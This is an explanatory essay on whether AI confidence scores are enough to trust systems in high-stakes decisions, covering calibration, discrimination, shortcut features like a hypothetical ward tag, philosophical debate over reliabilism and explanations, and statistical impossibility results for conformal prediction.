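# Are Confidence Scores Enough to Trust AI in High-Stakes Decisions?

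## Confidence scores, explanations and what trust requires

A confidence score is an AI system's estimate of the probability that its output is correct. Image classifiers that read medical scans produce such scores, and so do the large language models behind chatbots. A doctor or loan officer who knows how sure the system is can rely on it when the score is high and check its work when the score is low. Critics argue that people can't predict where a system will fail unless they also know why it makes its decisions. Judging this dispute requires being clear about what a score is, what counts as an explanation, and what people mean by trusting a machine.

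Suppose a radiologist opens a breast scan and sees that an AI system has labelled it malignant with 90% confidence. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) describes a similar system, which sorts breast images into healthy, benign and malignant. One version showed clinicians only the label, another added a confidence score for each category, and others also marked the tumour's likely position. What can the radiologist conclude from the 90%?

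A confidence score of 90 percent is less informative about an individual patient than it may seem, because it describes a group of cases. At best, it means that the system correctly labels nine in ten of the images to which it gives that score. A patient in this group also belongs to others, such as 34-year-old women with a scar from an earlier operation, and the system's record with those patients may be better or worse. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that assigns every patient the average rate of disease in the population. Its predictions match the overall frequency of disease perfectly but use no information about the individual patient.

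A confidence score also applies to a label, while the decision may depend on something else. In a hypothetical example from Humpherys and Jones, a system gives a patient with chest discomfort a 52% probability of acid reflux and an 18% probability of muscle pain. The remaining 30% is split among acute coronary syndrome, a clot in the lung and a tear in the aorta. If the patient certainly had reflux, the risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days would be 0.1%. Weighting the risk of each diagnosis by its probability gives 5.6%, which someone who sees only "reflux, 52%" cannot calculate.

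Confidence scores can also become unreliable when a system is used in a new setting. Humpherys and Jones imagine a mammography model whose developers built it where "probably benign" findings outnumber "low suspicion" ones by nine to one. If a clinic with a ratio of 60 to 40 uses it unchanged, an image that the model scores as 70% "probably benign" should get 28%. Such a difference between the data on which developers built and tested a system and the data it processes in use is called a distribution shift. Calibration can fail under these shifts, and Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that standard corrections to the scores can then make calibration worse.

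### Where the numbers come from

An image classifier computes one raw number for each possible label and converts these into probabilities. The usual conversion, the softmax, raises *e* to the power of each raw number and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. With raw numbers of 2.2 for "malignant" and 0 for "benign", the score for "malignant" is e^2.2 / (e^2.2 + e^0), or about 0.90. This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the classifier is right nine times in ten when it outputs 0.90, so developers have to measure how often it is right.

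Language models offer more ways to get a confidence score. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step they compute a probability for every possible next token. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) turns these probabilities into a score for multiple-choice questions by taking the probabilities of the letters A to D at the point where the answer belongs and rescaling them to add up to one. Open answers are harder to score this way because the probability is spread over many wordings of the same answer. The companies that sell access to the leading models also often withhold these probabilities, according to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which prevents outsiders from using the method.

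A simpler alternative is to ask the model for a percentage along with its answer, but these percentages tend to be high. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics problems from three fairly small models. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered near the top of the scale, as right ones did. Stated confidence also depends on how the model is asked for it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small models for a number from 0 to 100 and then for one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea". The rank correlation between the two was only 0.13. Some larger models do much better. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues,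 Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of percentages, and its answers were right more often as the percentage rose.

Another way to estimate confidence is to measure how often a model repeats the same answer, instead of relying on the confidence it states. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, sampled ten answers to each question, with some randomness, and used the share that matched the most common answer as the score. A correct answer the model has learned well should recur across samples, but so will a firmly learned error, which is why *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) cautions that consistency alone does not guarantee correctness.

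These methods can give quite different numbers for the same answer. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, then hedging words such as "probably" converted into numbers, and finally stated percentages. A score of "90%" is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

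### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between scores and frequencies. In symbols, a system is perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | score = s) = s

for every score *s* that it gives: of the cases scored 90%, 90% are right, and so on down the scale. To measure how far a system falls short, researchers usually sort its answers into bins by score. In each bin they take the gap between the average score and the share of right answers, and then they average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

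ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin *b*, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a system gives 600 answers with 90% confidence and gets 480 (80%) right. It gives another 400 with 60% confidence and gets 240 (60%) right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06. This value depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

People also use "calibrated" for weaker and stronger properties than this one. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint-replacement surgery, lists four levels of calibration. The lowest requires only that the average predicted risk match the average observed risk. The definition above is the third level, "moderate" calibration. The highest requires the match to hold for every combination of patient characteristics, which is what the radiologist would want for the woman on the screen. According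 to the review, several studies give evidence for only the lowest level but describe it in terms that fit a higher one.

Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well the scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The common measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Medical papers often use the same statistic for a different purpose. *Beyond AUC*, a guide to prediction models for cancer doctors, uses it to measure how well a model separates patients who have different outcomes. A model can do that well and still be poor at flagging its own mistakes.

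To see why both properties matter, suppose two systems each read 1,000 scans and get 900 right. The first, Flat, gives every case a confidence score of 90%. The second, Split, gives 800 cases a score of 99% and the other 200 a score of 54%.

| | Flat | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 of 1,000 scored 90% | 792 of 800 scored 99%; 108 of 200 scored 54% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.9 |
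| Errors among 200 cases chosen for checking | about 20 | 92 |

Both are perfectly calibrated. But suppose a hospital has enough staff to double-check only 200 scans. With Flat, it has to choose them at random, and they will include about 20 of the 100 errors. With Split, it can check the 200 doubtful cases, which include 92. If the staff correct every error in the scans they check, the error rate falls from 10% to 8% with Flat and to 0.8% with Split.

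Something similar happens with real models. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among repeated answers (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement had twice the resolution, a measure of how well scores sort cases by their chance of being right. Stated confidence had a good ECE because it stayed close to the average, much as Flat does.

Confidence scores can also be poorly calibrated but still useful for ranking problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of settling each of 87 open problems in geometric analysis. The estimates averaged 62%, but the model solved only nine problems, or 10%. Still, the AUROC was 0.71, and the 17 problems with the highest estimates included four of the nine successes, so the estimates would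 have helped a mathematician decide which problems to try first.

Poor calibration is the easier of the two faults to repair. A developer with enough cases whose answers are known can relabel the scores, for example by changing 90% to 80%. But relabelling that keeps the scores in the same order does not change the AUROC. In Grimbly's results, token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.82 on exam questions in English and 0.60 on exam questions in 16 African languages. A model that had to keep its error rate down to its English level could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions, and recalibration did not raise that share.

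Some confidence scores are too high and also fail to separate hard cases from easy ones. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, asked three models to diagnose skin conditions and rate their confidence from one to five. The ratings were too high. For the leading diagnosis, they averaged 4.1 to 4.2 and barely changed with how difficult dermatologists found the case. A clinic that referred only low-confidence cases to a human would miss many of the hard ones. The models were low- to mid-priced, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

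Even Split has no such trouble, but it still makes eight errors among the 800 cases it scores at 99%. Suppose all eight fall among 20 scans from one old machine. The system is then wrong on 40% of those scans, yet its calibration is still perfect because it gets the other 780 confident cases right. Those 20 scans form a failure region, which nobody could find from the scores alone. A failure region is a set of inputs, describable in advance, on which a system errs much more often than it does on average.

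### Explanations, readable models and mechanisms

Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guide for product designers, says that a confidence display shows how certain a model is, but not why or how it arrived at its output. Explanations are supposed to help supply that missing information. Most explanations of AI systems are post-hoc, meaning that a person or program produces them after the model has been built.

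Explanations come in several forms. Feature weights show how much each input raised or lowered the output. In a model that predicts readmission to hospital, for example, age might raise the predicted risk and a normal blood test might lower it. A heatmap colours the regions of an image that counted most. Other methods show similar examples from past data, or give a counterfactual, which is a small change to the input that would have altered the output ("with a lump 4 mm smaller, the label would have been benign"). A written rationale gives reasons in prose, and a language model can produce one for almost anything.

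*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) contrasts post-hoc methods with models that are interpretable by design. A points score for stroke risk, which might add one point for high blood pressure and two for an age of 75 or more, is its own explanation. Anyone can redo the sum, notice that it ignores some other illness, and expect the score to be less reliable for patients who have it. Large neural networks don't allow this, because no one can read through billions of numerical settings and work out their combined effect.

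Knowing the mechanism of a network that size could provide some of the same benefit. The mechanism is the internal computation that causes an output, as opposed to a description offered alongside it. A heatmap centred on a lump could come from a model that responds to the lump's ragged edge or from one that responds to a mark a technician left on the skin above it. Someone who knew the mechanism could tell which.

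Research on stated confidence gives an example of such knowledge. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarises findings that a language model computes its confidence while producing the answer, stores the result at positions next to the answer, and retrieves it when it outputs a percentage. It also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the internal signal for calibration and the signal for stated confidence lie in geometrically independent directions. If so, it is less surprising that a model can give a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 95%. Asking the model to explain why it is so sure would not have uncovered this.

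### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, which Google PAIR defines as willingness to take a risk because one expects a benefit. Reliance is behaviour. A radiologist relies on an AI system when she accepts its label and orders a biopsy or sends the patient home. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the two are only loosely linked, because people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. A radiologist with forty scans to read before lunch may accept the labels of a system she has little trust in. Her colleague may trust the same system and still check every label, because a missed cancer could lead to a lawsuit.

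Overreliance means following the system's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Accuracy alone won't reveal either. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, observe that people who accept every recommendation from an accurate system can perform well while merely complying with it. A radiologist who accepts all 1,000 of Flat's labels is right 900 times and overrelies 100 times. Her answers to a questionnaire might well show high trust without revealing the overreliance. An experiment testing whether scores or explanations help has to measure people's responses to wrong advice and right advice separately.

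The question of whether confidence scores are enough contains two questions. A developer or regulator wants to know whether anyone can predict a system's failure regions before it does harm, while a doctor wants to know whether the answer on the screen is wrong. Answering one doesn't answer the other. An engineer might discover the problem with the old machine, and the hospital might stop using the system on that machine's scans, without any radiologist becoming better at judging a particular image. A radiologist might also recognise a harmless cyst in a scan labelled malignant with 99% confidence and overrule the system, but have no idea whether it will make the same mistake next week.

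## The argument that reliability cannot be predicted without knowing why a system decides

Tesla's driving software once classified the full moon as an orange traffic light, and cars slowed down in the middle of the highway. Buijsman (2026) uses the incident in *Accuracy is not all you need!* to show how hard such mistakes are to anticipate. No one could have predicted this one just from how often the software recognised traffic lights, but someone who knew that it relied on a round shape and an orange colour might have.

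Critics of confidence scores turn this thought into a general argument:

1. A confidence score summarises how often a system was right on past cases.
2. That record supports the same trust in a new case only if the new case resembles the past ones in the respects on which the system's success depends.
3. Which respects those are is a fact about why the system decides as it does.
4. So without knowing that fact, nobody can tell whether the score will hold in new conditions.

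Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, give a medical example. Suppose a model has learned to diagnose COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. The virus mutates, and a few years later fewer patients have those symptoms. A doctor who knows which symptoms the model uses can predict that it will miss more cases, while one who knows only its past accuracy will find out when it starts missing them.

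### Two models with the same record

Suppose a hospital's developers build two models that diagnose a disease from scans. Half the patients in the hospital's data are ill. A certain lesion appears on the scans of 95% of the ill patients and 5% of the healthy ones. At this hospital, every scan with the lesion also has a ward tag, a small printed label in the corner, and no other scan does, perhaps because staff send everyone with the lesion to the same ward. One model uses only the lesion, and the other uses only the tag. Each outputs "ill" if its feature is present and "healthy" if absent, always with 95% confidence.

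The developers test both models on 1,000 patients whose scans they held back during training. Both models label the same 500 patients ill and the other 500 healthy. Each is correct for 475 patients in each group, and both are perfectly calibrated. No measure computed from these outputs, including accuracy, ECE and AUROC, could distinguish the models, and testing them on a million more patients from the same hospital wouldn't help.

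A second hospital buys the tag model. Half of its patients are ill too, but its staff put tags on scans at random. The model is right about tagged patients who are ill and untagged patients who are healthy. If a share *t* of the scans have tags, then

P(correct) = t × 0.5 + (1 − t) × 0.5 = 0.5

The model is right half the time, whatever *t* is, but still gives every answer 95% confidence. The sign model would do as well as before if the sign is as closely linked to the disease in the second hospital as in the first.

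| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of both models | 95% | 95% |
| Sign model: right answers | 95% | 95% |
| Tag model: right answers | 95% | 50% |
| Tag model: ECE | 0 | 0.45 |

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, recount how DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks relied partly on features that differed between the sources, such as the markers that distinguish the left side of the body from the right. Their performance fell by about half on images from new hospitals.

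The ward-tag example proves that the first hospital's record isn't enough to determine which model will work at the second, but it doesn't prove that an explanation is necessary. The second hospital could try the tag model on ten patients whose diagnoses it knows, and it should expect about five errors. A model that was right 95% of the time would make five or more errors in fewer than one in 10,000 such trials, so the hospital could send the model back without learning about the tags.

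### Trust without understanding

Reliabilists think trust can rest on this kind of evidence. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can explain the process. A child who looks out of the window can know that it is raining without knowing how eyes work.

Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2019) applied this view to computer simulations, which have too many steps for a person to follow. In their version, computational reliabilism, reliability has four sources: checks of the program against its equations and observations, tests of whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, the record of earlier simulations, and expert knowledge.

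Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended computational reliabilism to medical AI. They object that explanations only move the problem from trusting the system to trusting the explanation. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier is too complex to follow, so its developers add a second program that reports how the size, shape and colour of a mole led to the label. The second program may ignore variables that mattered, and a doctor can't tell this from an appealing heatmap. Someone would have to explain the second program too before the doctor had reason to believe it.

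This is a good objection to explanations that nobody has checked, but people can check an explanation by testing what it predicts. In the X-ray case, heatmaps highlighted the side markers. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, and the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. A reliabilist has no reason to reject explanations from a method that keeps passing such tests.

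Computational reliabilists also want more than a good score. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) calls an algorithm reliable if it tends to produce true outputs, and argues that a track record alone does not establish this. Durán looks for evidence in the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice behind it, and the scrutiny of a competent research community. One example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. It reached an AUROC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so memorisation alone did not explain the original result. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in believing the network's outputs, because facial traits alone are no basis for calling someone a criminal.

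That verdict seems right, but it concedes part of the critics' argument. Durán rejects the classifier because it uses only faces, and because nothing in criminology supports judging people that way. Those reasons already partly explain why the system decides as it does. Durán also compares reliable algorithms to microscopes, which people trust partly because their makers used the laws of optics that explain how microscopes work.

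*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) makes this objection in general form, arguing that an account of an artefact's reliability must include its internal features. It also raises two other problems, about how evidence of reliability gives warrant to the outputs and how opacity affects errors. The ward tag illustrates both. A respected hospital, a careful team and a standard validation test would support the sign model and the tag model equally, and wouldn't help anyone find the cause once the errors began. A careful team might have cropped the tags out of the images beforehand, but only if someone had suspected them.

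### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Another defence of opaque systems compares them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that much medical knowledge is similar, in that doctors know a treatment works without knowing why. Where doctors don't understand the underlying causes, London sees no good reason to prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one. That preference would lead to more missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

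Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine, takes a similar view in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). Shah says that doctors routinely prescribe some 4,900 drugs without fully knowing how most of them work, and trust them because of randomised trials. Shah argues that "judicious testing should be enough" for AI models too, except for automated systems that deny people jobs, bail or loans. For those, Shah thinks the law should require a causal explanation.

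Shah gives the example of a model that predicts which hospital patients are about to die. A visit from a priest turned out to be a strong predictor. Shah thinks doctors would be wrong to stop using the model on the grounds that priests don't cause deaths. They would use the prediction to decide when to call the family, and for that they need to know only that nine of the last ten such predictions were right.

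This is convincing as advice to a doctor on that ward. But for someone deciding whether to install the model elsewhere, the priest's visit is like the ward tag. It predicts death because people at the hospital have already realised the patient is dying. In a hospital where a chaplain visits every new patient, the model could raise many false alarms. A developer could not foresee this from the nine-in-ten figure without knowing about the priest.

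Trials have established the benefits of drugs whose workings nobody understands, but Ratti and Zuchowski think it doesn't follow that trials will do the same for AI. They find the comparison useful because it suggests a research strategy. Drawing on work by London and Jonathan Kimmelman, they describe drug development as a search for the conditions under which a molecule helps: the dose, the timing, which patients benefit and which should avoid it. A doctor can then check whether a particular patient meets those conditions. Ratti and Zuchowski want AI developers to supply similar information, including the data and equipment they used, the kinds of error they traded off against each other, and the decisions that the output should inform.

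Randomised trials of AI can establish benefits. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned women to breast screening by two human readers or by a process that included AI. Ratti and Zuchowski cite interim results from 80,033 women, which showed similar cancer detection rates and less work for staff. The full results, from about 106,000 women, were stronger. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The researchers showed that AI helped in that screening programme without having to explain its decisions.

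Applying such a result elsewhere is harder for AI than for a drug. Human bodies differ between hospitals, but usually less than scanners, paperwork and referral habits do. A drug's leaflet also lists warnings that a doctor can act on, such as those about pregnancy or kidney disease. The tag model would need the warning "do not use where staff assign tags at random", and its developers could write that only if they knew the model used the tags.

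### Which past cases count

A patient belongs to many groups at once, and even a detailed record of past cases does not show which group's success rate to use for that patient. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Suppose the tag model has diagnosed 900 patients at the first hospital and 100 at the second, and was right about 855 and 50 of them. Now a patient at the second hospital has a tag but no lesion sign. To estimate the chance that the model is right about her, we could use its success rate among all patients, which is 90.5%, or among patients at her hospital, which is 50%. But when the tag and the sign disagree, the tag model gives the opposite answer to the sign model, which is right 95% of the time, so the tag model is right about only 5% of those patients.

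Each of the three percentages correctly describes a group the patient belongs to. The 5% is the most useful to her doctor. A doctor who knew that the model used the tag could find that figure easily, but one who didn't would have to find the right combination of features by chance in a large set of records. Choosing the smallest group doesn't solve the problem, because that group contains only this patient. Its success rate is either 0 or 100%, and nobody knows which until the diagnosis is certain.

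Reliabilists have the same problem, because a process is reliable only over some range of cases. Hardly any image classifier is reliable over all possible images, most of which look like static. Over a narrower range, reliability depends on which people are included. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that systems for classifying faces by gender were about 99% accurate for light-skinned men but could be as little as 65% accurate for dark-skinned women. A reliabilist can respond by counting only cases with similar inputs and outputs, so that accuracy for light-skinned men isn't treated as evidence that a judgement about a dark-skinned woman is reliable.

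Whether two cases are similar depends on which features are compared. Two scans can look the same to a radiologist except for a tag that she ignores, but a model that relies on the tag will give them opposite labels. Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert offer a statistical answer to the reference class problem, but it is also about the population the data came from.

If future patients are drawn at random from the same population as the test patients, the two groups will tend to be alike in every respect, including those nobody has thought of. The system's average success rate then carries over, even if nobody knows which similarities matter or why the system decides as it does. The critics' argument therefore applies to changed conditions and to groups within the population for which the system succeeds less often than average.

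Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that test results alone can't establish a model's reliability, because they can't prove that future data will come from the same population. Infinitely many models also fit any set of data but disagree about the next case, so every estimate of a model's error depends on assumptions. Scientists can usually state where a traditional model applies in terms of things they can measure. This is much harder for a deep neural network, because nobody specified the features it should use. Scorzato concludes that people must be able to interpret a model to plausibly assess its reliability.

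That conclusion seems too strong. Scorzato also points out that scientists tested Newton's laws for over two centuries before discovering that they don't always hold, and few models are easier to interpret. Understanding a model helps people say where it should work, but they can still be wrong. Testing the tag model on ten patients with known diagnoses at the second hospital would reveal its failure even if nobody could interpret it. Scorzato allows that some uses require no estimate of reliability, such as when a network proposes new drugs and chemists test each one.

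### What an explanation leaves out

The respects that matter depend only partly on why the system decides, though the critics' argument treats them as depending entirely on that. The tag model's success depends on its use of the tag and on how closely tags follow illness at the hospital. Even a perfect explanation of the model would not include how closely tags follow illness.

Oh and Jin develop this point in a June 2026 paper. A reliability test compares a model's outputs with what happens in the world, and a faithfulness test compares an explanation of the model with the model itself. Neither compares how the model works with how the disease works, so even a perfectly reliable model with a perfectly faithful explanation does not establish the structure of the disease.

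One of their cases is a harder version of the ward tag. Suppose ill patients lie on the scanning table in a slightly different position from healthy ones at every hospital where anyone can test. A model that uses position will pass every test, however many of these hospitals are added. An ill patient who lies as healthy patients do could show whether the model uses position, but no such patient turns up. Researchers would have to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. To think of either, they would need some reason to suspect that position matters and isn't part of the disease.

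This case partly supports the use of explanations. The test results would give no reason to suspect that the model uses the position, but a faithful explanation would show that it does. The explanation is useful because a radiologist can combine it with the medical knowledge that position isn't a symptom.

Oh and Jin also imagine a model that is right about every possible input but reaches its answers in a different way from nature. A scientist who studied the model to learn how a disease works would be misled, but a hospital would have little to worry about, because a model that is always right has no failures to predict. Oh and Jin accept that reliability can justify believing a prediction. They object to treating an explanation of the model as an explanation of the world.

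### Accurate systems and worse decisions

Buijsman challenges the assumption, often made by defenders of opaque systems, that more accurate advice leads to better decisions. Buijsman describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on the task, apparently because they left more of the thinking to the AI.

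Buijsman's second reason why accuracy isn't enough is that people need to be able to challenge decisions. A rejected applicant who learns what data the employer used can correct a mistake in it, but can't dispute the reasoning if nobody knows what it was. An organisation that can't trace its mistakes may also fix fewer of them.

The recruitment experiment shows that a better system can produce worse decisions, but not that an explanation would have prevented them. Buijsman acknowledges that showing people feature weights or counterfactuals has generally brought little or no improvement, and suggests that these methods fail to give people real understanding. Buijsman proposes changing the AI's role. An opaque system may support a high-stakes decision if the people making the decision can explain it without referring to the system. Jobs in which a person only checks the AI's outputs would not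 meet this condition.

Reliabilists can accept much of this. Durán and Jongsma hold that a system's reliability justifies a doctor in believing its output, but that justifying action also requires deliberation about what is desirable for the patient. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* likewise separates epistemic from moral justification in its title, and it suggests that people who use machine learning generally adopt reliabilism already, without saying so.

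### Testing in place of an explanation

In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) makes the strongest claim for testing, that being able to run a model at will is sufficient for evaluating whether to trust it, even if its workings stay hidden. Shen defines trusting a model as expecting it to meet a specified standard on specified data, and someone who can run the model on any data can measure whether it does. For complex systems, Shen thinks being able to run the model is also necessary, much as engineers run an important program even after reading its code.

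The proof works only if the tester has the right data. Running the tag model on scans from the second hospital produces labels, but the hospital needs the true diagnoses to discover that half the labels are wrong. Nobody can collect scans from a hospital that hasn't opened, or symptoms from a variant of a virus that doesn't exist yet. Shen acknowledges that people have to infer the model's behaviour from other evidence when data from the intended use are unavailable, and that testing can require "enormous effort" in practice.

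Suppose a scan has 20 features that might affect the output, each either present or absent. Changing them one at a time takes 20 tests per scan. But a model may respond to combinations of features, and there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, of those. The list must also include the right features, and people won't try removing a ward tag unless it occurs to them that it could matter.

An explanation can make a system's errors quicker to find. Shen describes an image classifier that used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. Anyone who knows this can predict that the classifier will tend to find sauce in pictures that contain only a spoon, and to miss sauce when there is no spoon. A handful of photographs would be enough to check both predictions.

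Tests can also show why a model decides as it does. If a developer erases the tag from 50 scans and the label changes from "ill" to "healthy" every time, she has learned why the model gave those labels without looking inside it. The critics are right that predicting failure in untried conditions takes some knowledge of what the system depends on, but reading the model's internal computation is not the only way to get it. Researchers have run experiments to see how well that method works.

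The knowledge doesn't have to be complete. Learning that the tag model uses "something in the corner of the image" would be enough to predict trouble in a hospital that prints different things there. But partial knowledge is better at justifying distrust than trust, because finding that a model uses the lesion sign doesn't show that it uses nothing else. A model might follow the sign on sharp scans and the tag on blurred ones. A developer who examined ten sharp scans would find the sign behind every decision, and might approve the model for a hospital where scans are blurred and tags are random.

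## Mathematical limits on what confidence scores can guarantee

The ward-tag example shows how a confidence score can go wrong in a new hospital. Statisticians have proved more general results about what anyone can learn from past cases by any method.

Some of these limits apply even when nothing changes. Suppose a system gives 1,000 scans a score of 90% and labels 900 of them correctly, so it is perfectly calibrated. The scans come from 900 patients without implants and 100 with them. The 900 correct labels could cover 882 of the patients without implants (98%) and only 18 of those with them (18%). The system could even be wrong about every patient with implants and right about all the others. An average accuracy of 90% therefore guarantees nothing about accuracy for a group that makes up a tenth of the cases or less.

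### Guarantees for groups and for individuals

Conformal prediction is the best-known way to attach a mathematical guarantee to a model's outputs. It gives a range of numbers or a list of labels that contains the truth with a chosen probability, instead of a single answer with a score. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a doctor who tells a patient how far a drug will lower her blood pressure.

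Suppose the doctor has a model that predicts the drop, and records of 99 past patients whom the developers did not use to build it. For each patient, she takes the difference between the predicted drop and the actual one. She sorts the 99 differences and finds the 95th smallest, say 6 mmHg. If the model predicts a drop of 12 for a new patient, the doctor gives a range of 6 to 18. The new patient's difference is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 patients, so there is a 95% chance that it is among the 95 smallest and the range contains the actual drop.

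This works with any model, although a bad one gives wide ranges. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) explains that the only assumption is that the patients are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. But the 95% is an average over patients. Barber and colleagues point out that the doctor's ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if better results for older patients made up for it.

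A patient would prefer a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true outcome for people exactly like her. Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no method can guarantee this for every possible population unless its ranges are infinitely long on average. Their result applies to numerical outcomes and to measurements so fine that no two patients share exactly the same values.

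Two hypothetical populations show why it holds. In one, patients like her usually see a drop of about 12 mmHg. The other is identical, except that one person in a billion has exactly her measurements, and in those people the drug raises blood pressure by 50 mmHg. A doctor with 10,000 past patients would almost certainly have the same records in either case, so any method would give the same range. To be valid in both populations, the range has to include a rise of 50 about 95% of the time. The same argument works for a rise of 500, or any other number, so the range has to include nearly every value. Ruling out even a medically absurd rise of 500 requires an assumption about blood pressure.

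Confidence scores have a similar problem. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) cites related impossibility results for estimating the average outcome for a given input. If the outcome is 1 when a system is right and 0 when it is wrong, that average is the probability that the system is right about this patient, which is what she would want the score to be.

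Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve, in which the ranges are right for 95% of patients in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One wasteful way is to use ranges that are right for 99.5% of all patients. Even if the remaining 0.5% all belonged to one such group, they would make up at most 5% of it. They proved that essentially no method can do better, because "every group" includes the tenth of patients whose outcomes turn out to be furthest from the prediction. Since no two patients have the same measurements, some list of measurements picks out exactly those people, and no one can rule out such a group from past records.

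Protecting large groups makes the ranges moderately longer, and protecting small groups lengthens them more. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for everyone, raising coverage from 95% to 99.5% makes the ranges 43% longer. Protecting every group that makes up at least 1% of patients makes them 78% longer. All patients get these longer ranges, including those for whom the shorter ones were fine.

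### What assumptions and weaker guarantees can achieve

Stronger assumptions make individual guarantees possible. Tibshirani and colleagues note that if blood pressure depends linearly on the measurements, and the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for everyone, then the textbook range from linear regression is right 95% of the time for each patient.

A milder assumption is that similar patients have similar outcomes, but using it can take an enormous amount of data. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) bounds the error of one method that uses this assumption. If the bound's smoothness term is 1, and ignoring a logarithm, halving the bound takes about 8 times as many patients when the doctor uses one measurement and about four million times as many when the doctor uses 20.

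Predicting how much a treatment will help someone is harder still, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without it. Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026) proved in *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* that ranges for an individual's benefit must be infinitely wide on average, even under the usual assumptions of causal research. Methods that seem to succeed rely on further assumptions.

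The doctor can also settle for a weaker guarantee by listing some groups in advance, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35, and repeating the ranking separately within each. This gives a 95% guarantee for each group. But if a group has fewer than 19 past patients, its range is infinite, because the place she needs in the ranking is beyond the last patient.

She might instead want a guarantee for the patients most similar to each new one. Barber and colleagues proved that guaranteeing this for every possible set of similar patients is as hard as protecting every group if each patient has more than twice as many measurements as there are past patients. A scan of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains a million measurements, so a hospital that compared scans pixel by pixel would need about 500,000 past scans to have any chance of doing better. It would need far fewer if it compared scans on only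 five features, but someone would have to choose those features.

Lee and Ren offer a compromise that requires no assumption about the shape of the population. Their method draws neighbourhoods of patients at random and limits the error rate across them, using a kind of average that gives extra weight to high rates:

(average of rate^k)^(1/k) ≤ α

Here α is the target error rate. When k = 1, this is the ordinary average guarantee. As k grows, it approaches a guarantee that holds for everyone, which is impossible.

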